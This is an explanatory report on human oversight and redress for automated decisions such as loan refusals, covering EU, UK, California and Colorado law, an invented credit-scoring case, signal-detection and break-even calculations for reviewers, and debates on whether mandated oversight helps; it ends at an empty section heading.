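# Human oversight and redress for AI decisions: what can be done and what helps

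## What human oversight and redress are, and what the law requires

Banks, benefit offices, employers and online platforms use software to make decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan, whose benefit stops or which driver loses access to an account. An automated decision is one that software makes or largely determines, whether the software is a machine-learning model or a fixed list of rules. Such decisions usually come with two safeguards, human oversight and redress. Human oversight means that assigned people monitor the system's outputs and step in when one is wrong or harmful. Redress is any way for an affected person to have a decision reconsidered or corrected, or to receive compensation. The European Union, the United Kingdom, California and Colorado have statutes on one or both.

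Oversight, where it works, also protects people who never complain. Redress begins only when somebody notices a problem and has the energy to pursue it, but that person often knows facts that are not in any file. Both can fall short by being impracticable or by not being useful. A safeguard is practicable if an organisation can build and run it at the volume, speed and cost of the real setting. It is useful if it measurably reduces wrong decisions, or repairs them for the people they harmed. Almost any lender can give a supervisor a button that cancels refusals, but the button is not useful if the supervisor never presses it in the right cases. Having three experienced underwriters spend an hour on every application might well be useful, but a lender that handles thousands of small loans a week could not afford it.

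### A refused loan, from data to remedy

In an invented case, Maria Keller applies to an online bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank's software gathers her application form, a year of her account history and a record from a credit agency. That record includes an unpaid phone bill belonging to a different Maria Keller. The agency's model turns the record into a score of 540. The bank lends only to people who score above 600, so its software rejects her application before anyone at the bank has seen it.

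People did shape the outcome earlier, though. They chose the credit agency, tested the model, and set the cut-off at 600, when 530 would have let Maria through. Choices like these can prevent whole classes of error before anyone applies.

The next chance for a person to intervene comes between the score and the refusal, when the bank can assign a reviewer. A reviewer is a person who checks an automated decision before it takes effect or after a complaint. Replacing the refusal with a loan is an override, and the override rate is how often this happens. But a reviewer who sees a score of 540, a red flag and a queue of other files may simply agree with the refusal because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

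Suppose the bank refuses 400 applications a day and 40 of those refusals are wrong. A reviewer who finds and corrects 20 of the 40 has a hit rate of 50 per cent. If the same reviewer also turns 18 of the 360 correct refusals into loans, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. The override rate is then 38 in 400, or 9.5 per cent, but a reviewer who picked 38 files at random would have the same override rate. The workload is easier to calculate. At three minutes per refusal, review takes 20 hours a day, which three people can manage. At twenty minutes, it takes 133 hours, or about nineteen people.

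The bank might save money through selective automation, in which the software decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to people. That would not help Maria. Her score of 540 is well below the line, and because the false bill is in the data, the software would refuse her with high confidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists as a flawed assumption the belief that systems will hand unusual cases over to people. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may proceed if its designers built no mechanism for passing the case to a person.

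The next morning, Maria gets an e-mail saying that the bank cannot offer her a loan at this time. Her chances of changing that now depend on contestability, the degree to which an affected person can find and use grounds for overturning a decision. If the e-mail mentions the phone bill, she has a lot to work with, because she knows she never had a contract with that company, but if it mentions only "credit history", she has almost nothing to dispute. The bank might also advise her to pay down her credit card before she applies again. Advice about what a person could change about themselves to get a different result next time is called algorithmic recourse. It suits people whom the system has judged correctly, which doesn't include Maria, who has no need to change anything about herself.

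She writes back and asks the bank to look again. This is an appeal, a request to reconsider a decision, and she can send it to the same organisation or to an outside body such as an ombudsman or a court. If the bank's complaints desk only reruns the software on the same record, it will get 540 again. If a reviewer reads her letter and rings the phone company, the bank will reverse the refusal. Her case would then count towards the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that end in the appellant's favour. That rate excludes applicants who read the e-mail and gave up.

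The remedy has several parts too. Maria wants the loan, and may want compensation for any loss the delay caused. She also needs the agency to delete the bill, or the next lender will refuse her for the same reason.

### Four jobs that all go by the name of oversight

The bank's lawyers might describe any of several people as its "human in the loop", and their jobs have little in common.

A loan officer who must approve each refusal can stop Maria's before it reaches her. The wage bill grows with every application. A supervisor who watches a dashboard covers thousands of cases at almost no cost per case and will notice if refusals double overnight, but cannot detect one misplaced phone bill. An auditor who pulls 200 closed files each quarter has time to find out what happened in each. The audit may persuade the bank to drop a bad data source, which helps later applicants, but by then Maria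 has probably borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. An appeal handler hears only from people who complain, but they bring their evidence with them.

The EDPS document concentrates on oversight while the system is running, because a person can then still intervene before an output takes effect. It defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. It also distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, which legal writing tends to conflate. Oversight is meaningful when a person takes an active part that improves the decisions, rather than performing a formality. It is effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. A loan officer with time, training and authority may still miss the bill, and Maria would then not get her loan. A lawyer could call the officer's involvement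 meaningful, but it would not have been effective.

In this report, "meaningful human involvement" refers to a legal test. The test is met if a person really considered the case and had the power to decide differently. Whether this involvement improves decisions is a separate, empirical question.

### The GDPR, and when a score is a decision

The oldest of the statutes in force is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them "similarly significantly".

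An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least offer human intervention, a chance for the person to state their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If it relies on an authorising law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A benefit claimant may therefore have different rights from a loan applicant, depending on what the national legislature wrote. The conditions are stricter for especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

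Maria's case involves two companies, and each could say the other is responsible. The credit agency could argue that it only supplies a number and that the bank decides. The bank cannot explain a number it did not compute. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this kind of arrangement on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete any she believed to be wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, so she sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

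The Court held that the automated calculation of a probability that someone will meet future payments is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, and the lender would usually lack the information that the applicant needs. The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations whether or not anybody invokes it. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German lawyer's guide, takes the same view of the text.

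The ruling applies to Maria's case because a bank that refuses everyone below 600 draws strongly on the score. The agency must therefore fit within one of the three exceptions itself. However, the Court did not quantify "strongly". If a lender feeds the score into its own model with a dozen other inputs, the agency can reasonably argue that the article doesn't cover it, though the article still covers the lender's own fully automated refusal. A later ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, addressed how much a company must then explain.

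Legislators have not yet amended Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite it in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) later welcomed an early text from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure.

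A narrower change was still under consideration in a Council of the EU (2026) draft of 27 May. The draft includes a recital, an explanatory paragraph that guides interpretation, on when automation is "necessary" for a contract. It would let a lender rely on the exception for necessary automation even if a human could also have made the decision. Under the present wording, Maria could argue that full automation cannot be necessary because banks managed for a long time with loan officers, but the recital would defeat that argument.

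The member states settled their common position in October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on the 21st. Parliament should reach its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations on a final text can begin only after that, so the 2016 wording still applies.

### What makes involvement meaningful

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which raises the question of whether it still applies when a loan officer glances at each refusal and clicks to confirm it.

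*Better decision-making with AI* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), announced guidance on human intervention after a public consultation. The authority says that human intervention must contribute to the decision and may not be merely symbolic. It warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome, and it groups its questions for organisations under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. At Maria's bank, these might come down to whether the reviewer knows enough about lending to disagree with a score, whether the screen shows the phone bill or only the number 540, whether the file arrives before the refusal goes out and with enough time to read it, and whether anybody checks the reviewers' work. The guidance provides questions and examples but doesn't set a threshold for passing.

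The EDPS goes further. In its view, a process is equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It wants organisations to presume that the system is making the decision when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. It also doubts that operators have the authority their job descriptions give them, since they may fear the consequences of overriding the system and being wrong. These are recommendations, and the EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, but they come close to describing how a regulator might test whether human review is only a formality. Penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

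The Dutch authority states that if a person is meaningfully involved, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Maria then keeps her general rights under the GDPR, including the right to have false data corrected, but loses the specific right to contest the refusal and have a person review it. Under Article 22, oversight and redress are therefore alternatives. That might be acceptable if conscientious reviewers rarely made mistakes, but if they miss many errors, the people affected have fewer rights than if no one had reviewed their cases.

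### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts with the system and the people who oversee it. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these, including systems used for creditworthiness assessments and employment decisions. The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it (here, the bank).

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate": understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system. The Act requires a second person's check only for remote biometric identification,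 where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt from this rule if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The GDPR article sets no comparable requirements for the reviewer. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, Article 26 also requires the deployer to tell those people that they are subject to it.

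Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring that the person overseeing a system be able to override it, not merely be present. He says draft Commission guidelines support this reading, since a system stays in the high-risk class if the person placed after it cannot in fact overturn its output. But a regulator can observe only that the bank assigned and trained somebody, which Bauer calls a poor proxy for the ability to intervene. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in the problem, but his point seems right. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds a related weakness in how the Act divides responsibility. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but this focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of it. At Maria's bank, for example, the bank decides the length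 of the queue, not the provider.

Besides the notice under Article 26, the Act gives affected people a right to an explanation under Article 86. They can demand one from the deployer when a decision based on the output of an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation covers the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right still applies when a human signs off the decision, but it does not oblige anyone to reconsider it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough to let consumers challenge the decision effectively. Article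 86 does not specify how much detail that takes.

An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before most high-risk duties would have begun (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the application of sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Articles 14 and 26 are in those sections, so no bank has to comply with them yet.

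Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Because it is in Chapter IX, a postponement confined to Chapter III would not change that date. It is less clear whether Maria can use the right today, because it depends on the system being high-risk, and the classification rules are in section 1 of Chapter III, which does not yet apply. A bank could therefore argue for refusing her request until December 2027, though a cautious bank would answer it.

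### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has now replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* substitutes four articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". For example, a British bank no longer needs a contract, a statute or consent to fully automate an ordinary loan decision. Tight restrictions remain for sensitive data.

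In exchange, the safeguards extend to every significant decision that is based on personal data and made solely by automated means. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, get human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards no longer depend on which exception the organisation relies on, so they cover some people whose safeguards Article 22(3) leaves to national legislation.

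The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, but does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A minister may also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying arrangements that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their process is not "entirely automated" if it includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision, whether or not the person uses it. The police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as public security, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and that a person is meaningfully involved in doing so.

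California's new law, SB 947, is narrower but more exact about what a human reviewer must do. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. It covers discipline and dismissal at work, so it would not help a loan applicant. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information. Law firms' summaries of the bill give examples such as personnel records, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

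Under SB 947, a reviewer who has no independent support for the machine's output has to drop it, whereas an unsure reviewer at Maria's bank lets the refusal stand. It is unclear whether employers will look for real corroboration or just file the most convenient document. SmarterArticles suggests that reviewers will probably end up checking the machine's output against numbers the machine itself produced.

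After the decision, the employer must notify the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. The notice must include a contact and an offer to describe the data used. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required advance notice, but the new bill does not. Penalties run to $500 per violation. Only public authorities can enforce the law, so a worker cannot sue under it.

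Colorado is still writing the rules to implement its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and an interim draft appeared on 6 October 2026. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the researcher Kerry Thornhill describes a comment filed on that draft about disclosure, correction and reconsideration. Thornhill points out that it would not help a job applicant much to learn that an employer considered "employment information", whereas an applicant who learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve can check the record or dispute how the employer applied the criterion. Thornhill also asks for reviewers with authority to change the outcome, protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and records, made at the time, of what the reviewer considered. The state has not adopted these proposals.

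### What the reviewer must do, and what the applicant gets

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Demands on the reviewer | Entitlements of the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force, with amendments under negotiation | No stated qualifications | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest, for solely automated decisions based on contract or consent |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 | Competence, training, authority and support; ability to understand, override and stop the system | Notice that they are subject to a high-risk system |
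| AI Act, Article 86 | Original start 2 August 2026; present effect uncertain | None | An explanation from the deployer |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | "Meaningful" involvement, without a definition | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest, for significant solely automated decisions |
| California, SB 947 | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Corroboration from other information before the employer may act | Notice afterwards, and a description of the data on request |
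| Colorado | Rules in draft | Not settled | Disclosure, correction and reconsideration, with details in draft |

The AI Act sets demanding requirements for the overseer but gives the applicant only a notice that the system is in use and an explanation. The GDPR and its British successor give the applicant a way to contest a fully automated refusal, but contain almost nothing on whether the person who answers the complaint should be trained, independent of the original decision or able to see more than a score. A lender could meet the British requirements even if its complaints staff upheld every refusal, as long as they really considered each case.

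The European and British provisions in the table regulate who is assigned to oversight, what powers they hold and which channels for redress are open. None sets a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or a minimum time per file. This is understandable, since a legislature can hardly fix one error rate for every lender and benefit office. But an organisation can comply with all of the provisions and still have a safeguard that corrects almost no errors. How much they help depends on facts about reviewers and complainants that no statute can determine.

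Maria's options depend on whether a person has reviewed her file. If nobody at a German bank has, she can demand human intervention and contest the refusal, and since the SCHUFA ruling she can make the same demand of the credit agency. If a loan officer spent ten minutes properly reviewing the file but missed the phone bill, Article 22 gives her no claim against the bank. She would have to request her data from the agency, find the bill herself and have it removed before applying again.

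## Theory: when a second look improves decisions

A reviewer can uphold a wrong decision or overturn a right one. The loan officer who misses the false phone bill leaves Maria Keller without a loan. A more generous colleague might approve her loan, but would also lend to people with real debts who will not repay. Whether a second look helps depends on how many mistakes of each kind the reviewer makes and how many of the original decisions were wrong.

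### Spotting an error and acting on a suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study judgments based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint sound occurred. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs. The paper distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, or how well they can detect errors, from their response bias, or how readily they report an error at a given level of evidence.

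We can model the loan officer as having some degree of doubt about each refusal. Wrong refusals raise more doubt on average, but some correct refusals look odd and some wrong ones, like Maria's, look ordinary. The officer overrides the software when the doubt passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reverses more wrong refusals (hits) but also more correct ones (false alarms). To get more hits without more false alarms, the officer needs better sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong refusals from correct ones.

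A memo telling staff to be more critical of the software would therefore lower their threshold, while a screen that shows them the phone bill should improve their sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026) use this distinction to examine how interface design shifts people's thresholds.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.75), or 2.0. A reviewer who chooses which decisions to override at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero however many they override.

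Studies define hits and false alarms differently, which can confuse anyone comparing them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct AI advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice, in cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI. A high false-alarm rate in that sense is a sign of too much deference, whereas for the loan officer it is a sign of too much interference.

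Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, so the bank must choose a standard of fairness before a reviewer's hit rate for unfairness can be defined. If one reviewer thinks that equal scores should get equal treatment and another thinks that approval rates should be similar across groups, they will disagree about which refusals are wrong even if they both read every file perfectly.

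### The break-even rule

Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong before anyone reviews them. Out of N decisions, N × e are wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share h of those. The other N × (1 − e) are right, and the reviewer spoils a share f of them. Review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

h × e > f × (1 − e).

Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications, 5 per cent of them wrongly. The reviewer described above, with a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, would correct 3,000 of the 5,000 wrong refusals but also overturn 3,800 of the 95,000 correct ones. With the 2,000 wrong refusals that remain, the lender would have 5,800 wrong decisions after review, up from 5,000.

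Review adds more errors than it corrects here because correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, while the reviewer's hit rate is only 15 times the false-alarm rate. It would correct as many as it adds if 6.25 per cent of refusals were wrong. At 10 per cent, review would correct 6,000 errors and add 3,600. At 1 per cent, it would correct 600 and add 3,960. So if a lender improves its software without changing its review process, review that used to reduce errors can start to increase them.

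The reviewer in the example overrides too readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which multiplies the odds that a decision is right by the relative stakes of the two mistakes. With equal stakes and odds of 19 to 1, the reviewer should override only when the evidence in the file is at least 19 times as likely to appear if the refusal is wrong as if it is right. If sensitivity stays at 2.0 and doubt is normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong refusals, the hit rate at that threshold is about 32 per cent and the false-alarm rate about 0.7 per cent. Review then corrects about 1,600 errors and adds about 640.

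That is a large improvement, even though this reviewer misses two-thirds of the wrong refusals. A manager who looked only at hits would prefer the first reviewer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test that scores only hits rewards people for being suspicious. Its remedy is to include true but surprising statements alongside the errors and count false alarms too.

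Equal stakes are a strong assumption, though. In the original example, review is worthwhile if correcting a wrong refusal does at least 1.27 times as much good as a wrong reversal does harm. That is easy to believe for a benefit claimant who will lose their home without the money. For a loan, it depends on whose losses count. Maria bears most of the harm when a wrong refusal stands, and the bank bears most of the loss from a bad loan. A bank that considers only its own losses will therefore tell reviewers to override less often than one that also considers hers.

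### Reviewing only the people who appeal

The same lender could instead review a refusal only if the applicant appeals. If 10 per cent of the wrongly refused appeal, but only 1 per cent of the rightly refused, the lender receives 500 appeals from the first group and 950 from the second, so it carries out 1,450 reviews instead of 100,000. With the same reviewer, hit rate and false-alarm rate as before, it corrects 300 errors and makes 38 new ones.

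| Arrangement | Reviews | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Every refusal, original threshold | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3,800 | 5,800 |
| Every refusal, best threshold | 100,000 | about 1,600 | about 640 | about 4,040 |
| Appeals only, original threshold | 1,450 | 300 | 38 | 4,738 |

The improvement comes from the files, not the reviewer, because 34 per cent of the refusals under appeal are wrong, compared with 5 per cent of all refusals. Reviewing only the appeals also takes much less time. At twenty minutes a file, it takes about 480 hours, compared with more than 33,000 hours to review every refusal.

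However, appeals do nothing for the 4,500 wrongly refused people who never appeal, and another 200 appeal and lose. An appeals desk can look efficient because it handles few files and makes many justified reversals, yet correct only 6 per cent of the errors. Reviewing everything at the best threshold leaves fewer wrong decisions than appeals do, if the lender can afford it and its staff keep to the threshold.

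The calculation leaves out wrongly granted loans and the harm caused by delay, and it assumes that everybody agrees on which refusals are wrong. It also holds the hit rate fixed, but the rate could rise if appellants' letters supply facts missing from the file. If such letters raised it to 80 per cent, appeals would correct 400 errors. The hit rate could also fall as the software improves, because a reviewer who almost never meets an error may stop looking for them. The rates are invented, and in practice both reviewers' hit rates and people's willingness to appeal vary a great deal.

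### Why appeals can find errors cheaply

The most important assumption is that wrongly refused people appeal more often than rightly refused ones. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Steven Shavell (1995) explains why they might, and why a society would set up appeal courts when it could spend the money on better trials. He argues that litigants have information about whether a decision was wrong. If they have the right to start an appeal, the higher court hears only a subset of cases, in which mistakes are more common, whereas better trials would cost more in every case.

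The incentive depends on the cost of appealing. Suppose a successful appeal is worth €1,000 to an applicant, and reviewers reverse 60 per cent of wrong refusals and 4 per cent of right ones. An appeal is then worth €600 on average to an applicant the bank wrongly refused and €40 to one it rightly refused. If appealing takes €100 worth of time and trouble, only the first group will appeal, which economists call separation. If an appeal costs €10, both groups will appeal, and if it costs €700, neither will. A fee or a subsidy can in principle bring the cost into the range where only wrongly refused applicants appeal.

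Separation fails if people cannot tell that a decision was wrong, for instance because the bank mentions only "credit history" in its e-mail. It also fails if the reviewer is no more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one, as when the complaints desk reruns the software on the same record. It weakens if people who were wrongly refused find it harder to appeal than others do, for instance because they are ill or short of money. A fee that deters hopeless appeals will also deter some of these people.

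Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, argues that if only people with good cases appeal, a sensible judge will start treating the appeal itself as evidence of an error. The judge will then reverse more readily, which encourages people with bad cases to appeal too, so appeals no longer separate good cases from bad ones. Shavell had proposed that procedural rules should forbid judges to reason in this way, but Schwartz replies that a judge deciding an appeal has no reason to obey. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, defends the assumption that judges decide only on what happened at trial.

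Schwartz's point applies to the lender, because signal detection theory recommends the behaviour he describes. The odds that a refusal is right are 19 to 1 among all refusals but only 1.9 to 1 among those appealed, so a reviewer who wants to minimise errors should be much readier to override on appeal. If applicants learn of this, more of those who were rightly refused may appeal. If they appealed as often as the wrongly refused, at 10 per cent, there would be 9,500 weak appeals. Even with no change in the false-alarm rate, reviewers would wrongly overturn 380 of these refusals, more than the 300 errors that review corrects. The lender also can't hide from its staff that a file is an appeal, since the applicant's letter is often the best evidence in it.

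Real courts achieve separation only in part. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, though a failed appeal does not prove that the first decision was right. He notes that appellants do not pay the other side's costs or the court's, which encourages too many appeals. They may also gain less from a reversal than society does, which discourages appeals. The second effect could be large for automated decisions. If Maria's appeal exposed a faulty data source, thousands of other people would benefit, but she has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to appeal.

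He suggests letting appellants ask for a cheaper preliminary review. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. If a case has a 25 per cent chance of success, the expected benefit of a full appeal is only $62,500, which is less than it costs. A preliminary review would still be worthwhile if it could sort cases into those with a 10 per cent chance and those with a 90 per cent chance. On these figures, preliminary review is the best choice for cases with a chance of success between about 23 and 69 per cent. A complaints desk could do something similar by quickly checking whether an appeal identifies a disputed fact before reopening the whole file.

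Schwartz's other objection may matter more for software than it did for courts. He says that Shavell overestimates the value of appeals by treating the cases that reach trial courts as fixed, which leaves little room to make trials more efficient. Improving the first decision is even cheaper with software, because a bank that drops a bad data source only has to do it once to improve every later decision, while a more careful trial takes more of a judge's time in each case. Appeals work better for errors specific to one person, like Maria's. But when the same fault causes thousands of wrong refusals, waiting for each victim to complain is a slow and expensive way to find it.

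### Who can correct what

An individual loan officer would struggle to find a fault of that kind. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look at many cases over days or weeks and change the system or how the organisation uses it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders the retraining of a model.

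At Maria's bank, the loan officer belongs to the first layer. An analyst who notices that refusals involving one phone company keep being reversed belongs to the second, and a compliance officer who can make the bank stop using the company's data belongs to the third. Some problems, such as unequal treatment of groups, show up only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues also want information to pass between layers, so that a front-line reviewer who cannot fix a problem can flag it to somebody who can. They tried their framework on a hiring system and found a risk that two officially designated overseers would each leave the job to the other, so clear roles matter.

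Work in one layer can change whether another layer helps. If the analyst traces 2,000 of the 5,000 wrong refusals to the phone company's data and the bank removes that data, those errors disappear without anyone reviewing a file. But the remaining refusals are about 97 per cent correct, and the original loan officer, still checking all of them, would correct 1,800 errors and add 3,800 new ones. The bank should then stop reviewing every refusal, or at least raise the threshold.

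What each overseer needs is the subject of Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective in the role if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, gives them only a "pseudo-option".
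- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other conditions and make the results worse.

In signal detection terms, epistemic access mostly determines a reviewer's sensitivity, while causal power determines whether a suspicion leads to a correction. Intentions and incentives move the threshold for overriding. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who must file a report after every override. Having to explain may make the reviewer more careful, but a reviewer who expects to have no good explanation may let a doubtful output stand. They also describe a recruiter who must both invite the best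 candidates and correct unfairness in the ranking. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting candidates who look weaker.

The four conditions are useful for diagnosing why a particular arrangement fails. They are less useful for predicting whether one will succeed, because Sterz and colleagues count knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve the person's objectives, and leave open how much effectiveness a given setting requires. An organisation could apply the conditions in good faith, conclude that its reviewers meet all of them, and still fail the break-even rule.

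### The case against requiring oversight

If human review can add errors, a law that requires it might do harm. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that such laws do harm in a further way, by making bad systems acceptable. The argument in Green (2021) has roughly these steps:

1. Governments want to use algorithms for important decisions about people, and some of these algorithms are faulty or controversial.
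2. Policies respond by permitting the algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
3. People are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. They accept wrong outputs and override right ones.
4. The requirement therefore leaves the faults largely in place, while giving everybody a false sense of security about them.
5. When something goes wrong, the front-line reviewer looks responsible, and the agency and the vendor can avoid accountability.
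6. Even perfect review of individual outputs would not settle whether the government should be using the algorithm at all, but it would make the algorithm look legitimate.

Green concludes that governments should replace human oversight with institutional oversight as their main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

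The third step is an empirical claim, and under the break-even rule it can hold even when reviewers are like the one in the example, who catches most errors and still leaves the lender worse off. The fourth step depends on what an agency would do without an oversight requirement. If it would have to defend the algorithm on its merits, the requirement lets it avoid doing so. If it would run the algorithm unsupervised, even mediocre oversight might be an improvement, and Green's case is weaker. Which of these would happen probably differs from one government to another.

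### Replies

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but consider the research mixed. They say that operators have caught automated systems' errors in some settings and that researchers have learned a fair amount about what helps. These findings are a reason to find out when oversight works before giving up on it. They are also compatible with Green's first stage, which would allow human oversight where an agency has evidence for it. The dispute is mainly about who should have to produce that evidence and whether they must do so before the system goes into use.

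Blame is less disputed. The EDPS says that adding a human should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A loan officer who sees only the number 540 and has thirty seconds for each file lacks epistemic access, so the blame for Maria's refusal belongs with whoever designed the job.

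A drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this account. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. But these are the overseers' own perceptions. An employer may see the matter differently, and a philosophical definition won't stop it from disciplining the loan officer.

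Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Sterz and colleagues mention accountability and human autonomy, and Green himself discusses dignity and individual justice as reasons for human judgment. On this view, a person whose benefit stops has a claim to have somebody consider their circumstances and answer for the result, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than a human would. That could justify accepting some more errors, particularly if they give people too much rather than too little.

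The argument from dignity mostly supports redress, and gives little support to the kind of checking that Article 14 of the AI Act covers. A reviewer who cannot understand or change a decision cannot answer for it, so rubber-stamping fails on grounds of dignity as well as accuracy. Silent review, even when conscientious, is little better, because nobody hears Maria's side. An appeal at least gives her a chance to tell the bank about the phone bill, and can oblige a named person to reply.

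## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

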